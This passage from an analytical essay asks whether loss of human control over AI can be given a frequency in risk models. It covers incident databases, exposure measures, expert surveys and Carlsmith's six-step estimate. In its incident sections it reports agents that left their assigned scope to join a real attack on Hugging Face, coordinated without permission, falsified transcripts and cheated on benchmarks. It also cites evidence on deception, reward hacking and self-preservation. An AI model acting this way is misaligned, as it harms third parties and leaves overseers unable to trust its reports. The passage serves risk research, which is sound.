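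Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which responses people will like, so these ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers tested this on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the responses that a standard preference model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more common, which is better than the ratings alone would suggest, but it did not make them much less common either.

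The study examined consumer conversations one at a time, so it can't measure loss of control in institutions, such as whether a ministry's staff could still overrule its software. It can't even show whether the same user became more dependent over several months. Its definition also leaves out whether people's wishes affect what happens. Citizens of the prosperous country that cannot change course might understand their situation perfectly, judge it by their own values and vote accordingly. Under this definition they would not be situationally disempowered, even though their votes changed nothing. Conversely, a country could have many users with false beliefs and a government that still did what voters asked.

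*Who's in Charge?* suggests, but doesn't test, that economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. This could happen if people working with AI assistants outcompete people working without them, and the assistants distort their users' work.

### Whether many reasonable delegations add up

Even good evidence about individual decisions leaves open whether they add up to large-scale disempowerment. Bales doubts that this would happen easily. He concludes that if AI systems sought and gained substantial power, people might well lose some of theirs, but the most radical losses would require "extremely strong forms of AI empowerment".

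Much of Bales's argument depends on the AI systems' goals. A stock-trading system that only has to advise on one trade in the next minute has no use for control over civilisation, but a system with the goal of making as much money as possible, for ever, might have one. To dominate people for their labour or to stop them interfering, AI systems would also have to be strong enough to overpower people but weak enough that people were still useful or threatening. And force would have to work better than trade, which is often safer and takes fewer resources. Bales doesn't think that all of these conditions must hold, but he considers the case for them speculative.

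Kulveit and colleagues can accept nearly all of this, because in their scenario many reasonable delegations add up to a loss of control without any system having large ambitions. Bales sets such cases aside to focus on AI systems that actively seize power. In his notes he concedes that many systems with modest goals might together disempower people, and that many small claims on resources could leave people without enough. He says it would take a separate paper to work out how so many systems would interact.

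The remaining disagreement is largely about how institutions depend on one another, which determines how dangerous small losses of ability are. Suppose that correcting a harmful AI system requires auditors to notice the problem, journalists to publicise it, a court to rule on it, a legislature to change the law and a ministry to carry out the change. If each does its part 90% of the time, independently of the others, the correction succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If delegation lowers each figure to 70%, the correction succeeds only 17% of the time, although each institution has lost less than a quarter of its ability. But if any one of the five could fix the problem alone, the chance of success would still be 99.8% after the same drop to 70%.

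An experiment could test which is closer to the truth. A government could randomly assign 400 towns to four groups. One group would delegate nothing to AI, one would delegate benefit claims, one the auditing of those claims, and one both. The towns would use only AI systems with narrow tasks and no tendency to seek power. Each year, researchers would use Dahl's formula to measure the council's power over benefits, as the chance that a rule changes when the council orders it minus the chance that it changes without an order. The table gives invented results for three possibilities.

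| What the town delegates | Delegation is harmless | Losses add up | Losses compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Benefit claims | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Auditing | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The first pattern would support the view that people lose substantial power only to AI systems that are very powerful. The last would support Kulveit and colleagues, since the council would have lost almost half its power through two sensible decisions, with no ambitious AI system involved. This would be hard to predict from towns that delegated only one function, so studies of single institutions could easily miss it.

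The experiment would have to run for many years, because councils might keep their power until experienced staff retired. A reassuring result would also be weaker evidence than an alarming one, because national courts and ministries could step in when a town's own institutions failed. A country that had delegated its courts and ministries as well would have no such backup.

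## Whether observed data can give a frequency

Even a perfect measure of lost control would fill only the loss column of an event table. The table also needs a rate for each event, such as 0.01 per year for the great flood. Flood modellers can estimate rates from records of past floods. Several organisations now record AI incidents, so a modeller might hope to estimate rates for loss of control the same way.

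### What a rate needs

A rate is the number of events divided by the amount of exposure. Suppose 100 towns have let AI systems run their harbour gates for three years, and the systems have locked out the staff six times in total. The rate is six lockouts in 300 town-years, or 0.02 per town per year.

That number is reliable only if four conditions hold. People must agree on what a lockout is, including whether a ten-minute one counts. The count must be complete, because if the towns reported only half of their lockouts, the real rate is 0.04. The 300 town-years must be the right measure of exposure, which they aren't if some towns switched the system off every winter. And the next three years must resemble the last three. If the supplier replaces the software, the six lockouts are evidence about software the towns no longer use.

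The table applies these requirements to the five loss measures.

| Loss measure | Possible event | Source of a count | Exposure | Why the past may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and money | An incident above a damage threshold | Legal reports, insurance claims, news | Systems in use per year | New models and new uses |
| Decisions without oversight | A ten-point jump in the share | Decision logs, if their labels are reliable | Decisions | Reviewers may come to trust the system more |
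| Reversibility | A failed attempt to take a function back | Drills, if institutions hold them | Delegated functions per year | Skills decay, so later attempts fail more often |
| Concentration | An AI system gains the power to settle a decision | Charters and permissions, which miss informal power | Institutions per year | One supplier can change many institutions at once |
| People's power | A fall of one bit or more | None yet | People per year | Goals and options change |

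Deaths and money come closest to meeting all four requirements, which is an advantage of the most conservative measure. For the other measures, the modeller has to invent the event by choosing how large a jump counts as one, and a slow decline might never include a jump that large.

### One break-in or 700

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them began communicating with one another, and about 700 went on to join a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also found that agents joined even though they had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

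It seems right to treat the attack by 700 agents as one event, because the agents shared information and coordinated their work. An insurer would likewise treat a storm that floods 700 houses as one event with 700 claims. Counting the agents as 700 separate events would give an attack rate of 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, or 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Either rate would have a misleadingly narrow confidence interval, because a second run of the same test might produce no attack, or one with 2,000 participants. The number of attackers is better evidence of how large such an event can get than of how often one starts.

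Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives formulas that show how much this matters. If N agents act independently, and each has a probability F of doing something outside its permitted scope, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − F)^N.

If each of 1,200 agents has a chance F of 0.1% of causing an event, and the agents behave independently, the chance of at least one event is about 70%. If they all behave identically, the chance is 0.1%. A modeller who doesn't know how closely the behaviour of N agents is linked can say only that the chance lies between F and the smaller of N × F and 1.

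It is also unclear where the event begins and ends. METR investigated the period up to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Someone else could reasonably count these as one event or three. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a written rule that a campaign gets one record, however many things it affects. The rule makes counts consistent, but a rate based on it gives the Hugging Face attack the same weight as one agent's mistake.

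The five measures would also disagree about how much control people lost in July.

| Loss measure | Loss from the break-in |
|---|---|
| Deaths and money | The cost of repairs and investigation (METR alone used about $400,000 of computing credits) |
| Decisions without oversight | 700 decisions to join an attack, or one joint decision, that no person stopped in time |
| Reversibility | Close to zero, because nobody had handed over a function that people could not resume |
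| Concentration | Zero on paper, though for a few days agents acted inside another company's systems without its agreement |
| People's power | A small, temporary fall for Hugging Face's staff, who could not keep intruders out |

If keeping intruders out were one of eight goals that the staff could otherwise be sure of achieving, the last loss would be log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits. Bouke reports that a United Nations scientific panel treated the break-in as an early warning of loss of human control. The figures don't show why, because they measure only what people have already lost, and the panel was worried about what later agents might do.

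A warning scale handles that concern better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels, starting at Level 0, where nobody has observed any sign of loss of control. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. The levels rank how strong the signs are, so they can't replace either the loss or the rate in an event table.

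### What the incident databases count

Counts of AI incidents range from 22 to almost 20,000, mainly because their compilers look for different things. The OECD collects AI incidents and hazards of every kind from the news. The AI Incident Database also relies on media reports, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists its recent additions. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches posts on X for evidence that AI systems have deceived users or ignored instructions. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the Observatory's latest totals.

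Three narrower collections deal with agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers security incidents. Bouke includes only incidents with a first-hand report, such as one from the developer or a public body.

| Collection | Count |
|---|---|
| OECD | About 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026 |
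| Loss of Control Observatory | 158 in June 2026, 306 in July, 1,664 in the year so far |
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 199 |
| AI Incident Database | 109 new records from February to April 2026, 148 from May to July |
| METR | 44 |
| Bouke | 22 from January 2025 to September 2026 |

Only 72 of the 199 security incidents caused harm in real use. Researchers demonstrated another 89 on products that were already on sale, 28 came from developers' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns against agents. The researchers mostly demonstrated prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, but most of the real harm came from the agents' own decisions. A rate calculated from all 199 would therefore partly measure how active security researchers were, and it would overstate the role of prompt injection in real harm.

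The OECD's monitor, by contrast, can record many incidents as one. Its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports the observatory's July total, so more than 300 incidents in the observatory's collection appear as a single entry in the OECD's.

Legal reporting duties could make the count more complete, but only for incidents that the law covers. California's loss-of-control category covers only incidents involving death or injury, which would exclude most of what the observatory collects. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), by the observatory's researchers, criticises the EU's reporting deadlines as too slow for an emergency response, which may need information within hours. A fortnight's delay hardly affects an estimate of the rate, which depends instead on whether companies notice incidents and judge them serious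 enough to report.

### How reporting effort distorts a trend

Shaffer Shane and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting. They collected about 3.4 million posts published on X between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model reduced these to 183,420 possible reports, and a stronger model found clear evidence in 895. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

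Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of possible reports rose by a factor of 1.7, and complaints about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. More discussion of the subject therefore can't easily explain the whole increase. The increase could still be partly an artefact, for instance if users became more likely to attach the screenshots that the search requires, or if more people on X started using agents.

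Later figures show that extrapolating would have been unsafe and that no stable rate can be fitted to the counts. If incidents had kept growing at that pace, the observatory would have recorded about 2,000 in July. It recorded 306, fewer than in the 32 days to 12 March. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) correctly reports the July figure as nearly double June's. But if the 1,664 incidents run from January to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 a month, so June was unusually quiet. The observatory may also have changed its method since the spring.

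Trends in databases built on news reports depend on what journalists choose to cover. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME's Booth (2026). The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news coverage to favour stories that are novel, emotional or deadly, and to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. The growth from 109 to 148 new records in the AI Incident Database is also weak evidence because the editors may add an event long after it happened.

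Some incidents may also be hidden. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July break-in. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. If so, the number of recorded incidents could stay flat while the true number rose. Better detection could also raise the recorded number when the true number had not changed. If there were 100 incidents every month and the share that people noticed rose from 10% to 20%, the recorded number would double.

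### Four years with no severe event

The count may be zero for the most serious events. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, for example, found no catastrophic incidents. A count of zero still puts an upper bound on the rate, but the bound is higher than people tend to expect.

If severe events arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in n years is exp(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Solving exp(−λn) = 0.05 gives

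λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

| Years without an event | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

Four years without a severe event are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.75 a year, which would mean a 53% chance of at least one severe event in the next year. The true rate could also be one in a million, because 0.75 is an upper bound and not an estimate. Showing that a severe loss of control is as rare as the coastal town's great flood would take 300 years without a severe event.

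Observing many places at once gathers data faster, but only if the places are independent. If 400 towns each went four years without a loss of control, the resulting 1,600 town-years would give an upper bound of about 0.002 per town per year. But if all the towns relied on the same AI model, they could all fail together, and the data would be worth closer to four years of observation than 1,600. This approach doesn't help with a loss of control that would affect all of humanity, because there is only one world to observe.

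The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the event. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect an incident or trace its cause. A record with no events might then be only weak evidence that none occurred.

### Exposure that grows 4.6 times in a year

Four years without an incident are even less reassuring if most of the AI activity took place in the final year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 estimate for the research group Epoch AI, uses chip sales and chip performance to calculate how much agent activity the world's AI chips could support.

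Suppose people record 10 incidents in one year and 46 in the next, while capacity grows 4.6 times. The rate per unit of capacity hasn't changed, because 46/4.6 = 10. Other denominators give different answers. The rate per unit of the chips' raw computing power would rise, because that power grew only 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Exposure | Growth | Incidents per unit, year 1 | Incidents per unit, year 2 | Change in rate |
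|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1.0× | 10 | 46 | +360% |
| Raw computing power | 2.6× | 10 | 17.7 | +77% |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | 10 | 10 | None |
| Actual use (invented) | 8.0× | 10 | 5.8 | −43% |

The last row is invented because capacity is not the same as use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the units of text that language models process, is growing much faster than the supply of computing. Use can't exceed capacity for long, but companies can run their chips closer to full load or move them from chatbots to agents.

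The right row depends on what causes the incidents. Slips by individual agents should be roughly proportional to the amount of work agents do. A ministry's loss of the ability to overrule its software probably depends more on how many functions it has delegated than on how often the software runs. The calendar-time row matters whatever the cause, because people who live through the second year experience 46 incidents. A constant rate per unit of capacity is reassuring about the agents, but total harm can still rise as capacity grows.

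The same adjustment reduces the increase in the observatory's data. Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 over four months. If agent capacity grew steadily by a factor of 4.6 a year, it grew by a factor of about 1.7 in those months, so incidents per unit of capacity still rose by a factor of about 2.9.

It also weakens the zero-event bound. Suppose capacity had grown 4.6 times every year and the risk were proportional to it. If the latest year counts as one unit of exposure, the four years total 1 + 0.22 + 0.05 + 0.01, or about 1.28 units. The upper bound at the latest year's capacity is then 3/1.28, or about 2.3 severe events a year, three times the earlier figure. Exposure will probably keep growing. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's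 most capable models.

### A slow drift towards an unknown threshold

Gradual loss of control has no events to count, so dividing by exposure doesn't help. A modeller could instead follow an indicator and ask when it will reach a level from which people could no longer recover control. If the indicator starts at x₀ and rises by v points a year, it reaches a threshold x* after

T = (x* − x₀) / v

years. Suppose that 40% of a country's consequential decisions lack effective oversight, and that the share rises by five points a year. It reaches 60% in four years and 90% in ten. If nobody knows whether control becomes unrecoverable at 60% or at 90%, nobody knows the date to within six years, even with a perfect measurement of the share and its trend.

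Guessing a range for the threshold produces a probability. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the chance of crossing it changes from year to year.

| Year | Chance of crossing this year, if not crossed before |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

Here four years without an incident give no evidence about the fifth, and a model that assumed a constant yearly rate would be wrong in every year. The percentages also come from the guessed range, and the only data used to calculate them are the starting point and the trend.

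There may be no threshold, or it may depend on things the indicator leaves out, such as whether the courts still work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and even a widening gap would not establish a safety threshold or a probability of disaster, because existing safeguards might still be more than sufficient.

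The assumption of a steady trend is just as doubtful. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, extrapolate current trends and leave out the social mechanisms that could change them. In these scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies provoked political movements, regulation and refusals to adopt them, and the paper predicts that AI will too.

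Suppose we change the model slightly so that opposition makes each year's rise a fifth smaller than the last. The share then rises by five points, then four, then 3.2, and so on. It passes 60% in the eighth year instead of the fourth, and never goes above 65%. Data from the first two years, with rises of five points and then four, would hardly distinguish this future from the one in which the share reaches 90%.

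The critique is persuasive about extrapolation, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. It predicts major social conflict as AI spreads, which might weaken the institutions that people would use to regain control. It also describes how beliefs can change outcomes. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. A published forecast that a country will lose control in 2032 could likewise prompt a law that prevents this, or persuade officials that resistance is pointless. Flood modellers don't face this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

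### Plausible, with no probability attached

Even if incidents can't supply a rate for severe loss of control, laboratory studies might show whether AI systems have the properties that would make it possible. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for eight such properties. For each study, three of the researchers independently judged whether the test measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

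| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible, from few or narrow studies |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (such as recognising a test) | Weakly implausible |

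The label "weakly plausible" grades the evidence for a property, not its probability, so it can't be converted into a number such as 10%. A property that almost certainly exists could still get this label if researchers had tested it only in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues state that the label doesn't mean the risk is unlikely.

Even real probabilities for each of the eight properties would not be enough to calculate the chance that all eight are present. With a 50% chance for each, the chance of all eight would be 0.4% if they were independent and 50% if they always occurred together. Uuk and colleagues did not model how the properties combine.

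More laboratory work would improve the grades only up to a point. No study in the review scored high on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that any study of the most dangerous properties could, because a responsible researcher can't test for self-replication by releasing a system that might be capable of it. They also suspect that their sample contains too many striking positive results, since studies that find nothing attract less attention.

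### Unauthorised actions per million tasks

A more optimistic modeller can reply that nobody should start with the end of human control. Some narrow rates are measurable now. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a formula for one, the policy violation rate:

violation rate = (1/N) Σ qᵢ

N is the number of tasks, and qᵢ can be 1 if the agent broke a rule during task i and 0 if it didn't. If a company logs 12 unauthorised actions in 3 million tasks, the rate is 4 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 7. If it logged none, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1 per million. Because n counts tasks rather than years, the rule can give a useful bound within a week, instead of the 300 years it takes to rule out rare disasters.

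This seems right, and such rates meet most of the requirements. A company can define the event in advance, search all its logs and count every task. Surveys can produce similar rates for the public. In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026, the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident showed no detectable increase after the release of Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model. The denominator is the number of people asked, so the result doesn't depend on how many victims posted about their incident or spoke to a journalist.

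Published research is further behind. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found none that reported everything needed to estimate how risk builds up over an agent's attempts. Only 20 recorded both harmful actions and safe stops, and 79 did not distinguish agents that failed from agents that ran out of attempts.

These omissions matter because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to break a rule. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finishing the task properly and a 1% chance of doing something unauthorised on each attempt. The table uses Bouke's formula to show the chance that the agent ends up doing something unauthorised.

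| Agent | Up to 10 attempts | Up to 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Has an 8% chance of stopping safely on each attempt | 6.5% | 10% |
| Never stops by itself | 9.1% | 43% |

A rate per task is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In one benchmark that Bouke describes, letting agents abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

The rate of unauthorised effects also depends on the agent's environment. Bouke splits the chance of such an effect into the chance that the agent attempts one and the chance that the attempt succeeds. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment did not block the action. If a benefits office gives an agent permission to issue payments, the agent's rate of unauthorised payments could rise immediately, even though the agent has not changed.

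The mix of tasks can have a similar effect. Developers' figures imply that agents coordinated without permission about 47 times as often on tasks that no agent solved as on tasks that agents solved. If the share of unsolved tasks rose from 1% to 10%, the average rate would almost quadruple.

Narrow rates can inform decisions when these conditions are stated. A company can compare two versions of an agent, an insurer can price a policy against mistaken payments, and a regulator can require a limit on attempts. But these rates don't show how much control people have. In the prosperous country that cannot change course, the AI systems might follow every rule they were given and have a violation rate of zero.

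Observed incidents also don't give a rate for severe events. Flood modellers can use small floods to help estimate large ones because rain and rivers cause both, but 700 cooperating agents are a different kind of event from 700 separate slips. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored their 698 incidents from 5 to 9, with 516 at 5, 152 at 6, 29 at 7, one at 8 and none at 9. They used the scores to prioritise further investigation, not to measure severity, so the falling counts can't be extended to catastrophes.

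Suppose agents perform a billion tasks a year and take 4 unauthorised actions per million tasks, or 4,000 a year. To get the rate of severe events, a modeller has to multiply 4,000 by the fraction of unauthorised actions that become severe. If none of the 4,000 became severe, the 95% upper bound on that fraction is 3/4,000, so the upper bound on the rate is 3 severe events a year. A year with no severe events would have given the same bound without any data on small incidents. To get a tighter bound, the modeller needs a figure for that fraction from a source other than the incident count.

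## Whether expert judgement can supply the missing frequency

If nobody can count how often small incidents grow into a severe loss of control, a modeller can ask people who study AI for their best estimate. Nuclear engineers did something similar in the 1970s, when they estimated the yearly chance of a severe accident at a type of reactor that had never had one. They broke the accident into steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and the operators fail to restore cooling one time in 10. The reactor would overheat once in a million years. Engineers can estimate this without waiting for an accident because pipes burst and pumps fail often enough across the industry for them to count these failures. They need judgement mainly for the steps with little data.

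People also have to make decisions before there is a record of losses. A government that hands benefit claims to an AI system is acting as if the risk were acceptable, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Carlsmith (2021) makes the general point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people's actions often express bets about the future even without an explicit forecast. Stating a rough probability is probably better than leaving it unstated, because critics can then challenge it.

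### One probability for two outcomes

The best-known survey is now dated, because its respondents answered in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the views of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Some respondents gave a probability for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, and each of them saw only one.

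| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version describes only one way the first could come true, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing example odds of rare events.

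A modeller who wanted one number from the first version would also have to choose between the median and a mean three times as large. Even a stable number would be hard to use, because the question combines extinction and disempowerment. Two respondents might both answer 10%, one because they put extinction at 9% and disempowerment at 1%, and the other because they put extinction at 1% and disempowerment at 9%.

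The question doesn't define "similarly permanent and severe" either. Some respondents may include a prosperous world that people can no longer control, while others may exclude it because nobody is suffering. Like any yes/no endpoint, the question also leaves out smaller losses of control.

### Missing horizons and wide disagreement

An event table needs a yearly rate, which can't be calculated from a probability without a time limit. Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. That is compatible with almost any rate, since even an event with a rate of 0.1% a year has a 95% chance of happening within 3,000 years. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years, equivalent to about 1% a year or more. The same 10% over a century would be about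 0.1% a year. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, many experts give no time frame, and they also mean different things by "doom".

Several recent statements give no probability, concern something other than loss of control, or both. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's warning is about control, but "meaningful" could be 2% or 40%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes the newest survey of AI researchers, which found that more than half favour slowing or stopping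 frontier AI development. People with very different probabilities could share that policy preference.

Group estimates depend heavily on who is in the group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked an adapted version of the 2023 question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. That is about three times the researchers' 2023 figure, but the audience had chosen to attend, the wording had changed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, so the difference doesn't show that researchers have become more worried. The updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

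Experts still disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes estimates from effectively zero to 99%, and finds that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. That might explain some of the low estimates. But Carlsmith notes a bias in the other direction, because people who work on these risks, and their friends and colleagues, are heavily selected for being worried about them.

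The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt, involving 22 people, to bring the two sides together. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.12%. A decade without a catastrophe would be hardly any evidence for either side. If each group's risk is constant over 75 years, the chance of such a decade is about 97% on the concerned group's view and nearly 100% on the sceptics'.

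### Points on an exceedance curve

Some newer forecasts are much closer to what a risk model needs. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers, from May and June 2026, to questions with a defined loss and a date.

| Event caused by AI | Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
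|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Any | Not reported | 62% | Not reported |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the rate is constant, a 62% chance of the smaller event by the end of 2050 means about 4% a year. Experts think that if the event happens by 2050, there is an even chance that it happens by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which fits a constant 4% reasonably well. Superforecasters gave a similar answer to the experts for this event, at 70%. The 5% chance of the larger catastrophe under rapid progress works out at about 0.2% a year.

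So judgement can produce a rough exceedance curve without a record of past disasters, but this one is for deaths and damage. None of the reported questions is about loss of control. The closest is how many of the world's ten largest economies will count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. Two do now, and the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that four or more will by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Citizens of the newly authoritarian countries would lose influence to rulers, not necessarily to AI systems. But the question shows that a panel can forecast a loss of influence if there is a published index of it.

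### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's estimate comes closest to applying the nuclear method to loss of control. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming that any earlier steps have happened.

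| Step | Carlsmith's probability | All steps so far | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% |
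| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 50% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The 5.4% after step 5 is the probability of disempowerment itself, so it is more relevant to a model of lost control than the final 5% that people usually cite. Step 6 adds the separate claim that disempowerment would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future. Someone who expected AI systems to govern well might accept the first five steps and reject the sixth.

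Step 5 also gives a 40% chance that failures costing more than $1 trillion grow into a permanent loss of control, the kind of figure that incident counts couldn't supply. Carlsmith stresses how large that jump is, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The 40% isn't based on data, whereas an engineer could test a hundred pumps to estimate how often they fail.

Small changes in the inputs change the result substantially. Adding ten percentage points to each probability, capped at 100%, raises the result from 5% to about 13%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether step 3 should be 40% or 50%. Carlsmith tried low and high values and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith also admits that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.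 In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The number of steps may also bias the answer. People are reluctant to call anything 98% likely, so each extra step tends to pull the product down. People also find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as Carlsmith recognises, because the same person chose both sets of numbers and was already used to the first. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the steps are all things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Using steps that must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety might produce a higher estimate of the risk.

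Carlsmith's 5.4% covers only systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so it also leaves out passive loss of control, such as the gradual drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Carlsmith gives another reason the nuclear method may not suit AI. An AI system might actively work against the people containing it, whereas radioactive contamination, though hard to clean up, isn't trying to spread. A system that can defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat the others too, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent would understate the risk.

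### Finding unsafe control without probabilities

Researchers have nevertheless started to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose a framework in which assessors trace the paths from an AI system to possible harm, then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band. Severity refers to the harm, so loss of control is a step on the path to it. The method would also allow an analyst to end the path at the loss of control itself, for example at "staff cannot resume benefit decisions within six months", but the analyst would still need a probability for every step.

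Advocates of another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), think that an analysis should not start by looking for failed parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that traditional hazard analysis works well when an accident begins with a broken component in a predictable system. AI systems learn, adapt and develop new abilities, and harm can occur even when every component does what its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues also cite researchers who hold that classic probabilistic frameworks cannot apply to loss of control in complex systems that include AI.

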